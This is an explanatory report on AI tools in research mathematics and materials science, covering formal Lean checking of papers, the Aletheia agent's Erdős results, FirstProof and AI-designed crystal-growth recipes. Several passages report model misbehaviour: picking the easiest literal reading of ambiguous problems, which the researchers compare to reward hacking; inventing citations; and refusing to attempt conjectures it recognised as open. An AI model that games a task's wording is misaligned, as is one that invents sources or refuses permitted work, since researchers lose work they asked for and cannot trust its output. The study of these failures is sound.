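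Even a correct answer that a paper contains an error would be of little use to its author, who needs to know where the error is and whether a result depends on it. The 263 real mistakes in *To Err Is Human* average more than four per paper, which suggests that most papers contain some error.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Because serious errors are rare, a model can catch most of them and still be wrong in most of its flags. In a hypothetical set of papers, 5 of 100 propositions are false. A model that catches 80% of the false propositions and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones would make, on average, 4 correct flags and 9.5 false alarms, so only about 30% of its flags would be right.

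In general, if a share *p* of the propositions is false, the model catches a share *d* of these, and it wrongly flags a share *a* of the true ones, the share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

With *p* = 0.05, *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.1, this gives 0.04 / 0.135, or about 0.30. If half of the propositions were false, 89% of the same model's flags would be correct. The 83.2% from *To Err Is Human* does not carry over to a search for false theorems, partly because that checker counted mistakes of every size, which are common.

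The formula also shows how self-criticism can help. Suppose the model reviews its 13.5 objections and discards 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct objections. That leaves 3.6 correct objections and 1.9 false alarms, so about 65% of the remaining objections are correct. The model finds slightly fewer errors, but the author avoids most of the work of checking false alarms.

Repeating the check produces many more objections but few useful finds. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that produces ten objections per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. Ten runs produce about 100 objections and, on average, one useful find. If the runs are independent, there is still about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them finds the error. The researchers therefore divided papers into parts and merged the reports instead of collecting more separate reviews.

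A list of objections that is 70% wrong may still be worth reading. In the example, only one of the 86.5 propositions without a flag is false, so the chance that any one of them is false has fallen from 5% to about 1.2%. An author who can reject a bad objection in ten minutes would spend about an hour and a half on the false alarms and learn of four false propositions. If each objection took a specialist two days, the false alarms would take 19 days.

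### What Lean can and cannot check

When a model objects in ordinary language, somebody has to judge the objection. A formal proof leaves most of that work to a computer. In Lean, the author writes every definition, statement and step in a strict language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. The claim about the loss function becomes

`∃ x, ∀ y, f x ≤ f y`,

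which means that there is an *x* whose value *f*(*x*) is no larger than any other. To refute the general claim, a model can define *f* as *e*⁻ˣ and prove in Lean that this statement is false for it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the counterexample is correct. The kernel does not accept an argument because it sounds convincing, and it does not overlook a missing step.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. If the paper restricted *x* to the numbers from 0 to 10 and the model left this out, Lean would accept a correct refutation of the wrong claim. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, compares this to a pupil who miscopies an exercise and then correctly solves the miscopied version.

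The same difficulty arises when AI writes the mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to 新智元, researchers later found some Lean code that differed from the text of the manuscripts. A group led by Martin Vechev at ETH Zurich built HumanLean to help people compare the two.

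The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to relying on such proofs at all. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and generalizing it until it becomes part of their shared knowledge. This takes scarce human attention, which a flood of unreadable proofs uses up. The argument has force against long formal proofs that nobody studies, but less against error-finding, where the result is often a short counterexample. For example, anyone who knows the function *e*⁻ˣ can understand in a minute why it has no minimum.

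### Published papers rewritten in Lean

In early December 2026, Google DeepMind released a collection of research papers that AI had rewritten in Lean. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites an outside count of 27,939 papers in 42 repositories and lists Gemini 4 among the models used. The repositories cover periods from before 1500 to 2026, but those for the early centuries were still empty when 新智元 checked. About 90% of the papers date from 2021 or later, according to *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, which a reader, miho, contributed to the Czech technology site Root.cz.

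Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, the project's website, states that Lean's kernel has checked the proofs and that none of them uses `sorry`, a command that lets an author leave a proof unfinished. According to the site, people still need to check whether the formal statements accurately represent the papers.

Some proofs depend on what the project calls megatheorems. These are known results that nobody has yet proved in the project's library, so the model adds them as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The website lists their wording among the things that people need to verify. Anything can be proved from a false axiom, so if the model misstates a megatheorem and makes it false, Lean could accept a refutation of a correct paper. The project records which megatheorems each paper uses, so a reader can at least see which ones to check.

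While translating the papers, the model sometimes failed to prove a statement and looked for a counterexample instead. By 新智元's count, 1,109 records, about 4% of the collection, contain a section titled "Refuted Key Results". Miho adds that 75% of the papers have remarks about differences in wording or other smaller objections.

One refutation involves the same mistake as the loss function example. Several theorems in a paper on Bayesian learning, which uses probabilities to update a model as data comes in, assumed that a loss function reaches its minimum. Gemini produced a function that gets ever closer to zero without reaching it, added the missing condition and proved the corrected statements. The project's notes list this as a repairable gap. In a 2026 paper on quantum computing, the model found four possible discrepancies in the statements and the setup, none of which affected the paper's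 algorithm or its conclusions about complexity.

Other objections are more serious and concern work that had passed peer review. Miho describes a 2025 study in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* on ergodic theorems, which deal with long-run averages. According to the study, certain averages approach 1, but in the model's counterexample their real part stays at one half. The model repaired this result by another method but also reported problems it could not repair. A paper from ICALP 2026, a computer science conference, adds a rule to a proof system and concludes that the larger system is more powerful. According to the model's analysis, the new rule already follows from the old ones, so adding it changes nothing. Its objections cover three of the paper's claims, and it offers no repair.

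Google DeepMind cautions that a discrepancy is not always an error in the paper. The author may have relied on a convention that specialists take for granted, or the model may have mistranslated the text. Miho adds that the model may have worked from an outdated version of a paper. A specialist can settle many of these cases fairly quickly, because the computer has already checked the counterexample and the specialist only has to compare two statements. The project's records list the original authors as not yet contacted, so it is unknown how many of the 1,109 refutations they would accept.

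## The open problems Google reported the same week

The research that Luong and Mirrokni presented on 11 February 2026 is much better documented than the testers' stories. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, the mathematics agent built on Deep Think, and links to its prompts and raw outputs. The other paper, by Woodruff and colleagues, explains how researchers used Deep Think on problems in theoretical computer science, economics and physics. It covers the cryptography error and includes many of the proofs in full.

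### How Aletheia works

Aletheia gives the Gemini model three roles. A generator writes a candidate solution, and a verifier checks it. If the verifier finds no fault, Aletheia returns the solution. If the verifier finds small faults, a reviser corrects them and the verifier checks the new version. If it finds a critical flaw, the generator starts again. If the number of attempts reaches a preset limit before the verifier approves a solution, Aletheia can report that it has none.

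Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical prose, whereas AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system, wrote formal proofs. Aletheia's verifier is another call to a language model, so it can approve a wrong proof.

Keeping the verifier separate still helps. The developers noticed that a model often identifies a flaw it had missed when it is given the finished solution without the long reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model may miss the flaw at first because training rewards confident guessing, or because the long reasoning lends misleading support to a wrong conclusion.

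Aletheia can also search the web, mainly to get its citations right. Without a search tool, the model often invented references. In a proof about a type of knot, for example, it relied on a theorem from a nonexistent paper, for which it gave a journal, volume and page numbers. Internet access alone did not fix this, but training the model to use search and a browser made invented references much rarer. The remaining errors are harder to spot. One answer cited a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" that the paper does not contain.

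Aletheia can give up on a problem, which matters to anyone who has to check its answers. On Google's internal test of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. It answered 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems and scored 98.3% on those 29.

To see what the agent adds, the researchers gave plain Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems (described below) that Aletheia had answered successfully. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem. The comparison favors Aletheia because it includes only Aletheia's successes. Four of the five problems Deep Think failed to solve already had answers in published or circulated papers, which suggests that much of Aletheia's advantage came from finding the right paper.

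### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website ErdosProblems.com catalogs more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. By late 2025, several people had announced AI solutions to problems on the site. Such announcements reveal little about how often AI fails, so *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open. Aletheia ran from 2 to 9 December 2025. Mathematicians then spent weeks reviewing the output, with non-specialists removing the clearest failures before specialists read the rest.

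| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia returned as possibly correct | 212 |
| Solutions that the mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 4 |

Aletheia gave no solution to 488 problems, which saved the mathematicians a lot of reading. But 137 of the 200 solutions they could grade were fundamentally wrong, even though the verifier had passed them. Nearly all of the problems were probably beyond the model, so correct solutions would be rare and even a fairly strict verifier would pass more bad solutions than good ones. The base model was also considerably weaker than the one Google had by January.

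The drop from 63 to 13 has a different cause. Fifty solutions were valid proofs, but they answered questions Erdős had not meant to ask. Suppose, to invent an example, that a problem asks whether there is a set of whole numbers such that every large number is the sum of two members. The set of all whole numbers works, so the literal answer is yes. Anyone in the field would know that the question was about sparse sets, even though it isn't worded that way. Feng and colleagues found that when a question was ambiguous, the model tended to choose the easiest reading to answer. They compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system meets the literal terms of its goal without achieving its purpose.

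Sometimes the problem itself was misstated. Erdős-75 is the problem of finding an infinite network in which every large finite piece contains a large set of points with no links among them, but which still needs uncountably many colors if linked points must differ in color. Aletheia gave a correct answer to the problem as posted, based on a 2020 theorem. Outside experts then pointed out that the network was also supposed to have no more points than the smallest uncountable infinity. Erdős had left this condition out of the 1995 paper from which the website accurately copied the problem.

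For five of the 13 meaningful answers, Aletheia found that someone had already published or circulated the solution. For four more, it produced its own argument, and the researchers later found an earlier solution. It fully solved two problems that seem to have been open, Erdős-652 and Erdős-1051, and answered one part each of two others, Erdős-654 and Erdős-1040.

Erdős-654 is the question of whether any set of *n* points in the plane, with no four on a circle, must include a point that has almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia's answer is no. Its construction places *m* points on the vertical axis at heights 3¹⁰, 3¹¹, 3¹² and so on, together with their mirror images below zero. It places points on the horizontal axis in the same way, using powers of 2, for a total of *n* = 4*m* points.

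A circle crosses each axis at most twice, so if four of these points lay on one circle, two would be on each axis. By a theorem from school geometry, the product of the two heights would then equal the product of the two horizontal positions, apart from sign. That would make a power of 3 equal to a power of 2, which is impossible here. From any point on the vertical axis, the points on the horizontal axis come in mirror pairs at equal distances, so they contribute only *m* different distances. The other points on the vertical axis contribute at most 2*m* − 1, so the total is at most 3*m* − 1, which is less than three quarters of *n*. The same count works for points on the horizontal axis.

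The construction is neat, and a good student could have found it. Erdős also posed a version in which no three points may lie on a line, which rules out this arrangement. Aletheia attempted that version too but got it wrong.

Erdős-1051 took more work. It concerns an increasing sequence of whole numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, … that grows so fast that the 2ⁿ-th root of *a*ₙ eventually stays above some fixed number greater than 1. The sequence 4, 16, 256, …, in which each term is the square of the one before, is an example. Must the sum

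1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + 1/(*a*₃*a*₄) + …

be irrational? Aletheia proved that it must. Suppose the sum were a fraction *p*/*q*. Write *P*ₙ for the product of the first *n* terms of the sequence and *R*ₙ for the part of the sum from 1/(*a*ₙ*a*ₙ₊₁) onward. The denominators of all the earlier fractions divide *P*ₙ, so *qP*ₙ*R*ₙ is a positive whole number, and *R*ₙ is at least 1/(*qP*ₙ). Aletheia showed that in this case the 2ⁿ-th root of *a*ₙ approaches a limit *L* greater than 1, and the 2ⁿ-th root of *P*ₙ approaches *L*². But *a*ₙ*a*ₙ₊₁ grows faster, since its 2ⁿ-th root approaches *L*³. The remainder *R*ₙ therefore becomes smaller than 1/(*qP*ₙ), which is a contradiction.

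The mathematicians corrected small errors in several of the successful answers. The proof of Erdős-1051 used strict inequalities where they did not hold. The solution to Erdős-652 cited a 1992 theorem that nobody could find, and a similar theorem from 1998 has different exponents. Both arguments still worked after the corrections, and Kevin Barreto has since formalized the Erdős-1051 proof in Lean.

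### How new and how important?

Feng and colleagues propose rating such results on two axes, mathematical significance and the AI's share of the work, so that readers don't overestimate them. They rated their own results as follows.

| Significance | Mostly human | Human and AI together | Essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | | | Erdős-652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1: minor novelty | | | Erdős-1051 |
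| 2: publishable research | Complexity bounds; arithmetic volumes | Independence polynomials; generalization of Erdős-1051 | Eigenweights |
| 3: major advance | | | |
| 4: landmark breakthrough | | | |

Level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from very minor to extremely influential papers. Level 3 means a paper in one of the five leading journals, and Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to that level.

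The eigenweights paper contains the strongest autonomous result in the table. Eigenweights are constants in a formula that connects geometry with number theory. Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had calculated some of them but did not know a general formula. Aletheia found one with methods from algebraic combinatorics, a field the three did not know well. Feng asked Aletheia about three families of symmetry groups in turn, and all three answers were correct. He then wrote the paper himself, because the researchers hold that only people can take responsibility for a paper's contents.

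In the paper on independence polynomials, the mathematicians Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo studied arrangements of particles in which no two particles can occupy neighboring positions. Reversing the usual division of labor, Aletheia supplied the overall strategy and several key lemmas, and the mathematicians worked out the details, often with simpler proofs of their own. They later had the result formalized in Lean, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics.

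The eigenweights and independence results came from a wider test on research problems, and Aletheia made no progress on most of the others.

Other mathematicians' main criticism of the Erdős results is that the problems were easy. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that people generally regard the Erdős problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. One of them, Erdős-397, which Aletheia had also solved, turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

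Feng and colleagues largely agree, concluding that the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". The answer to Erdős-1089 is in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. This makes the results less impressive as mathematics, but it also suggests a practical use for models, because there may be many questions that existing methods could settle if the right specialist had a free week, and a model can try them all.

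A related criticism is that a model may reproduce a proof from its training data and present it as new. The researchers searched the model's reasoning on the four rediscoveries for signs that it had copied the earlier solutions and found none. They admit that this cannot rule out "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model repeats, without a source, an argument it absorbed in training. They therefore describe their count of new results as an upper limit. The revised Erdős study of 5 February moved Erdős-935 from the new solutions to the rediscoveries and counted five new ones. The Aletheia paper of 10 February counts four.

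### A counterexample with three items

The clearest result in the paper by Woodruff and colleagues concerns a problem in which items arrive one at a time and each must go permanently to one of several agents. The aim is to maximize the total value to the agents. Each agent's valuation is submodular, which means an item adds no more value to a large collection than to a smaller one inside it. For example, a second umbrella is worth less than the first.

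The greedy rule gives each item to the agent who gains most from it at that moment. It always achieves at least half of the best possible total. In 2015, Korula and colleagues proved that it achieves at least 50.52% on average if the items arrive in random order. Proving a further conjecture would have raised this to 56.7%. In any arrival order, an item can be moved to the end, or left in place with a copy added at the end. According to the conjecture, the copies bring no more gain than the moved items when the gains are summed over all items and averaged over all orders.

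Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Vahab Mirrokni gave the model the 2015 paper and asked it to find an open question there and solve it. They also gave it instructions about rigor, which they have not published. The model picked this conjecture, which sounds plausible because the first copy has already used up some of the demand, and refuted it with a counterexample with two agents and three items, here called *a*, *b* and *c*.

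| Items held | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10.1 | 10 |
| *b* | 10.1 | 7 |
| *c* | 10.1 | 11 |
| *a* and *b* | 15.2 | 17 |
| *a* and *c* | 20.2 | 16 |
| *b* and *c* | 20.2 | 16 |
| all three | 25.3 | 21 |

Suppose the items arrive in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. Agent 1 gets *a* and gains 10.1, while agent 2 would have gained 10. Agent 2 gets *b* and gains 7, while agent 1 would have gained 15.2 − 10.1 = 5.1. Agent 1 gets *c* and gains 20.2 − 10.1 = 10.1, while agent 2 would have gained 16 − 7 = 9.

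If a copy of one item is added at the end, it goes to the agent who doesn't have that item, because the agent who has it gains nothing from a second. A copy of *a* is worth 17 − 7 = 10 to agent 2, a copy of *b* is worth 25.3 − 20.2 = 5.1 to agent 1, and a copy of *c* is worth 16 − 7 = 9 to agent 2. The three gains total 24.1.

Moving the items adds less. If *a* moves to the end, the order becomes *b*, *c*, *a*. Agent 1 gets *b*, agent 2 gets *c*, and *a* then adds only 5.1. Moving *b* to the end also adds 5.1. Item *c* is already last and adds 10.1, so the three gains total 20.3.

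The conjecture is about the average over all six orders, so one order is not enough to test it. The total for moving is 20.3 in every order. The total for copying is 24.1 in one order, 18.1 in another and 20.1 in the other four. The average for copying is therefore about 20.43, slightly more than 20.3, so the conjecture is false.

The refutation rules out one way to prove the 56.7% guarantee, but it does not show that the greedy rule falls short of that figure. The best possible figure remains unknown.

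A patient reader can check the whole argument by hand, so it is one of the easiest of Google's research claims to confirm. It is harder to judge how impressive the discovery was. According to Luong and Mirrokni, experts had struggled for a decade to prove the conjecture. But people trying to prove a statement may not spend much time looking for small counterexamples, and machines are well suited to searching through small cases.

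### Working methods

The counterexample came from a single request, though Woodruff and colleagues write that a model rarely solves a deep problem in one attempt. They recommend breaking the problem into small lemmas, suggesting a strategy, and saying exactly what each mistake is so that the model can correct it.

Euiwoong Lee of the University of Michigan worked this way on Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard algorithm, by Michel Goemans and David Williamson, represents each point as an arrow of length 1 and separates the arrows with a random plane through the center. It guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible result. Lee wanted a better guarantee when the arrows fit in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. Researchers had managed this only for two and three dimensions.

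Lee saw that it would be enough to prove one geometric fact. Suppose a random plane cuts a space containing many arrows, no two of which point in nearly opposite directions. The fact to prove was that there is always a reasonable chance that the two sides receive clearly different numbers of arrows. The model's argument was by contradiction. If the claim were false, there would be arrangements with ever more even splits, and a limiting arrangement that is perfectly balanced. Perfect balance would require every arrow to have an opposite, which the condition on the arrows forbids.

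The idea was right, but Lee could not verify the proof. It had gaps, and it used measure theory and other parts of analysis that Lee had last studied as an undergraduate, almost twenty years earlier. So Lee asked for the theorem behind each difficult step, looked up the exact statements and gave them back to the model, which then wrote a longer proof that Lee could follow. The proof shows that the guarantee exceeds 87.8% in any fixed number of dimensions, but not by how much.

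For networks in general, no fast algorithm can beat 87.8% if the Unique Games Conjecture holds and P ≠ NP, as nearly all experts believe. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Researchers seeking better guarantees can now look only at special cases like Lee's.

Lee's original request was also an example of balanced prompting, because Lee asked whether the geometric statement was "always true", which allowed for either a proof or a refutation.

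The model sometimes identified a statement as an open conjecture from a paper in the prompt and refused to attempt it. To avoid this, the researchers removed the paper and supplied only the definitions and the statement. This helped with a conjecture about Steiner trees, the shortest networks that connect a set of points.

The researchers automated some of the checking for long calculations. The model proposes a formula and writes a program that compares it with numbers obtained in another way. If the program crashes or the numbers disagree, the system sends the error message back to the model, which corrects the formula or abandons the approach. Woodruff and colleagues used such a loop to calculate the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. The integrals were difficult because they contained terms that become infinite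 at certain points. The model rewrote them using Gegenbauer polynomials, a family of functions that absorbed the infinities and turned an endless series into a finite sum.

A numerical check is a good way to catch a missing factor of 2. It cannot prove a formula, because the formula may hold at every tested value and fail elsewhere. It also doesn't help with an argument like Lee's, which contains nothing to compute.

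Unlike the Erdős study, the paper is a collection of successes. It gives no count of the problems where researchers tried these methods and made no progress, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

### The FirstProof trial

Around the time of the upgrade, on 5 February 2026, a group of mathematicians published FirstProof, a test of ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet released. They gave everyone until the end of 13 February to try the questions. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that Aletheia solved six of the ten, according to most of the experts they consulted.

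The researchers pasted the questions unchanged into two versions of the agent. Version A used the same base model as the February release of Deep Think, and version B used the January model. Both produced solutions to the same six of the ten problems. The team emailed the solutions to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline, and the lead organizer later confirmed that they had arrived in time.

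| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critical flaw | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

The score of six counts the better solution to each problem. Version A solved four, and version B solved five if problem 8 counts. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose the preferred solutions. A user without that expertise would have had no easy way to choose between the conflicting answers to some problems.

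The flawed proof of problem 7 shows how hard the choice can be. It uses the Euler characteristic, a number that extends counting from finite sets to geometric spaces. If a symmetry swaps all the members of a finite set in pairs, the set has an even number of members. The proof assumed that the Euler characteristic of a space must likewise be even, but this requires the space to be finite in a suitable sense, which the proof had not established. Aletheia's verifier missed the mistake. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) later used the proof as a hard case for another AI checker. To make the test fair, the paper kept only the first argument and added an assumption that specialists take for granted, because the checker might otherwise have flagged something other than the mistake.

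Two of the seven experts considered the argument for problem 8 incomplete, and most found parts of it sketchy, but none said that it contained an error. One objected to a step that smooths a surface along its edges. Feng and colleagues reply that they counted a solution as correct if a journal could publish it after minor revisions, and that the experts disagreed about what counts as minor. They concede that many of the solutions lack the exact theorem numbers that the organizers required in citations.

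Google's team chose the experts, some of whom had ties to the company, so the result is not an official score. The organizers explain in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that the first round was an informal experiment in which they set no rules and graded nothing. In the second round, between March and June 2026, they tested and graded four systems themselves, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

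In a side experiment, the researchers Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff solved problem 10 with the publicly available Deep Think, which makes this the most relevant result for subscribers. They sampled several answers and combined the best parts. This took much less computation than Aletheia used, but it required enough expertise to recognize the good parts.

### Where such systems stood in December 2026

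Within ten months, AI systems moved well beyond the February results. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that in September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. Google reserves the top level of its scale, which was empty in February, for results of this kind.

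Google DeepMind's own work had also become more ambitious. Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) that the company posted a proof of one case of the conjecture on 2 December 2026. The conjecture is about number systems in which factorization can fail to be unique. If √−5 is added to the whole numbers, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be broken down further. Each such system has a class group, a finite object that measures how badly unique factorization fails. In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each possible class group should occur.

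A team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 found the proof with guidance from Carlo Pagano, a mathematician who had also worked on Aletheia. A computer checked the main theorems, whereas in February Aletheia had relied on a language model to approve its proofs and on mathematicians to find the ones the model should have rejected.

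## The crystal-growth recipe designed for a Duke laboratory

Google's second early tester, the Wang Lab at Duke University, develops recipes for growing crystals. Unlike a formal proof, which a computer can check, such a recipe has to be tested in a furnace. According to Google, the laboratory used Deep Think to improve its methods for growing complex crystals, which might lead to new semiconductor materials. The model designed a recipe for thin films larger than 100 μm (0.1 mm). Google called this "a precise target that previous methods had challenges to hit".

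Google did not name the material, publish the recipe or say how many attempts the laboratory made. Its wording implies, but does not state, that the laboratory grew such a film. Google also did not specify whether "previous methods" meant the laboratory's own or all existing methods. Google DeepMind's product page and *Gemini for Science*, Google's page about its research tools, also mention the case but add no data.

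The 100 μm is almost certainly a width. The title of Google's video about the case refers to 2D semiconductors, which are crystals one or a few atoms thick. A single layer of molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂), a common example, is about 0.65 nanometers thick, so a stack 100 μm high would have more than 150,000 layers.

The Duke target width of 100 μm is ordinary for the field, though it may have been hard to reach with this laboratory's material and furnace. According to CoShare Science's *Making wafer-scale 2D semiconductors*, Kaihui Liu's group at Peking University has used another method to make single-crystal MoS₂ wafers 4 cm across, 400 times as wide. In a 2023 press release that Lab Manager republished, Sang-Hoon Bae of Washington University in St. Louis said other researchers were studying such material at sizes of tens to hundreds of micrometers.

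### The laboratory and its later paper

Haozhe "Harry" Wang, whose Duke University profile lists him as an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering, has run the laboratory since 2023. Three days before Google's announcement, he described his work in Duke Engineering's *Duke’s Semiconductor Game Changers* (2026). He gave graphene and MoS₂ as examples of his materials and named quality and yield as one of the biggest challenges. He said AI had so far been most useful for characterizing materials and identifying defects. He did not mention a growth recipe, so MoS₂ is only a plausible guess for the material, which Google did not name.

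The laboratory already had links to Google. *Welcome Your New Lab Mate* (Tie, 2025) describes ATOMIC, an optical microscope that Wang's group connected to OpenAI's ChatGPT and an image model from Meta so it could examine 2D materials by itself. Google DeepMind collaborated on the project, and Wang acknowledged cloud-computing credits from a Google academic program.

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., August 2026) gives a fuller account of recipe design. It describes an extended version of Co-Scientist, Google's system of cooperating Gemini agents for scientific research, and reports that the system used Deep Think to adapt growth recipes to a laboratory's constraints in minutes. Single layers of MoS₂, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide then grew on the first attempt.

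*一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙, 2026), an interview with Wang in a Chinese science newspaper, connects this work with Duke. Wang's students kept saying that they needed to read more papers and try settings for several more months. With the settings the AI recommended, the material grew at once. Wang added that people remained very important and called the process a collaboration between people and AI. The saving of several months is based on the students' guess about experiments they never had to run.

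The film Google described in February probably belongs to the same line of work, but the abstract of the August paper gives no film sizes to confirm this. The three first-time successes are also hard to judge, because all three materials are well studied and the abstract gives no success rate for experts who adapt published recipes. If an expert's first attempt works half the time, three successes in a row would happen one time in eight. If it works 80% of the time, they would happen about half the time.

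### How vapor becomes a film

Google has not said how the laboratory grew the film, but chemical vapor deposition (CVD) is a common method for these materials. *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?* (Correa, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for MoS₂. Small boats inside a quartz tube hold powdered sulfur and molybdenum trioxide. A furnace heats the tube until both powders evaporate, and a stream of gas such as argon carries the vapors to the substrate, the surface on which the film grows.

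Molecules land on the substrate, move across it, react and often leave. Occasionally, enough of them meet to form a nucleus, a cluster large enough to be stable. More atoms attach to its edges, and it spreads into a flat crystal, typically a triangle. If growth continues, neighboring crystals join into a continuous film. Where two crystals with different orientations meet, they form a seam called a grain boundary, which usually impedes electrons.

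Researchers are still working out how 2D semiconductors grow at the smallest scale, so nobody can simply calculate a good recipe from theory. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2026) watched MoS₂ form under an electron microscope and found amorphous nuclei, whose atoms had no regular crystal pattern (*Atomically resolved two-dimensional amorphous nuclei formed during MoS2 chemical vapor deposition*). A Japanese team led by Hiroo Suzuki of Okayama University saw molten droplets of starting material drive the growth of 2D semiconductors, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Real-time view reveals 2D semi growth secrets*.

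The grower sets the temperature of each powder, which determines how fast it evaporates, and the temperature of the substrate, which affects how far molecules travel before they attach or leave. The gas flow determines how quickly the vapor arrives and how diluted it is. At lower pressure, the same flow moves faster through the tube and the vapors spread more easily. A longer run produces larger crystals but also gives new nuclei and second layers more time to form. The substrate can influence the crystals' orientation, and scratches and dirt on it give nuclei places to start.

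The settings interact, so a grower cannot optimize each one separately. Suppose the crystals are too small, and the grower raises the furnace temperature so that molecules travel farther. If the molybdenum trioxide sits in the same hot zone, it also evaporates faster. More vapor then reaches the substrate and more nuclei form, so the crystals may end up even smaller. To prevent this, the grower would have to use less powder or move the boat somewhere cooler, then check that the ratio of molybdenum to sulfur was still right.

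In *Data-knowledge dual-driven intelligent framework for full-chain, experiment-efficient synthesis of 2D dendrites*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how growth settings interact for rhenium diselenide, which they wanted to grow as branched, snowflake-like crystals. In their statistical model of five settings, the temperature of the rhenium source accounted for about half of the influence on branching, and the concentration of the rhenium solution for 27%. The crystals stayed compact below 600 °C and branched above it. The selenium temperature and the hydrogen flow had no single best values, because their effects depended on the other settings.

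### How many nuclei are too many

A square centimeter measures 10,000 μm on each side, so it has room for 100 × 100 = 10,000 squares that are 100 μm wide. If crystals are to reach that width before they run into each other, there can be no more than about 10,000 nuclei per square centimeter. In general, *N* nuclei per square centimeter leave each crystal an average width of

10,000 / √*N* μm.

To double the width, the grower has to cut the number of nuclei to a quarter.

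Real nuclei do not form on a grid, which makes the task harder. If they appear at random places at the same moment and grow as circles at the same speed, a crystal reaches a diameter *d* (in centimeters) without touching another only if no other nucleus lies within that distance. The chance of this is exp(−π*Nd*²). About 4% of the crystals would reach 100 μm untouched with 10,000 nuclei per square centimeter, and about 73% would with 1,000. But 1,000 circles of that size cover only 8% of the surface, so a grower who wants a continuous film has to let the crystals keep growing until they meet.

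Google's claim is about films, and a film's width is a poor guide to the size of its crystals. *Kinetic acceleration of MoS2 growth by oxy-metal-organic chemical vapor deposition* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that slow reactions in one promising, scalable type of CVD lead to crystal domains only nanometers across. Grains 100 nanometers wide correspond to ten billion nuclei per square centimeter, a million times the limit above. A film of such grains could still be much wider than 100 μm. The Duke result would be harder to achieve if each crystal, not just the film, were that large.

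Growers have several ways to reduce the number of nuclei, and all of them cost something.

| Change | Why fewer nuclei form | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supply less metal vapor | Fewer molecules meet on the surface | Slower growth, and perhaps gaps in the film |
| Heat the substrate more | Molecules travel farther, and small clusters break up | Crystals may lose sulfur or decompose, and fewer substrates survive the heat |
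| Clean and smooth the substrate | Nuclei have fewer places to start | More preparation, which is hard to repeat exactly |
| Add a little oxygen | It removes some small nuclei | It also eats away at the larger crystals |
| Lay a second substrate face to face with the first | Less vapor gets into the narrow gap | Uneven supply over large areas |

Slower growth can be a serious drawback. For a crystal to reach 100 μm across in 20 minutes, the growth time Huang and colleagues used, its edges have to advance 2.5 μm a minute, or more than a hundred rows of atoms every second. If a weaker vapor supply halves that speed, the run takes 40 minutes, and both powders have to keep evaporating in the right proportion throughout.

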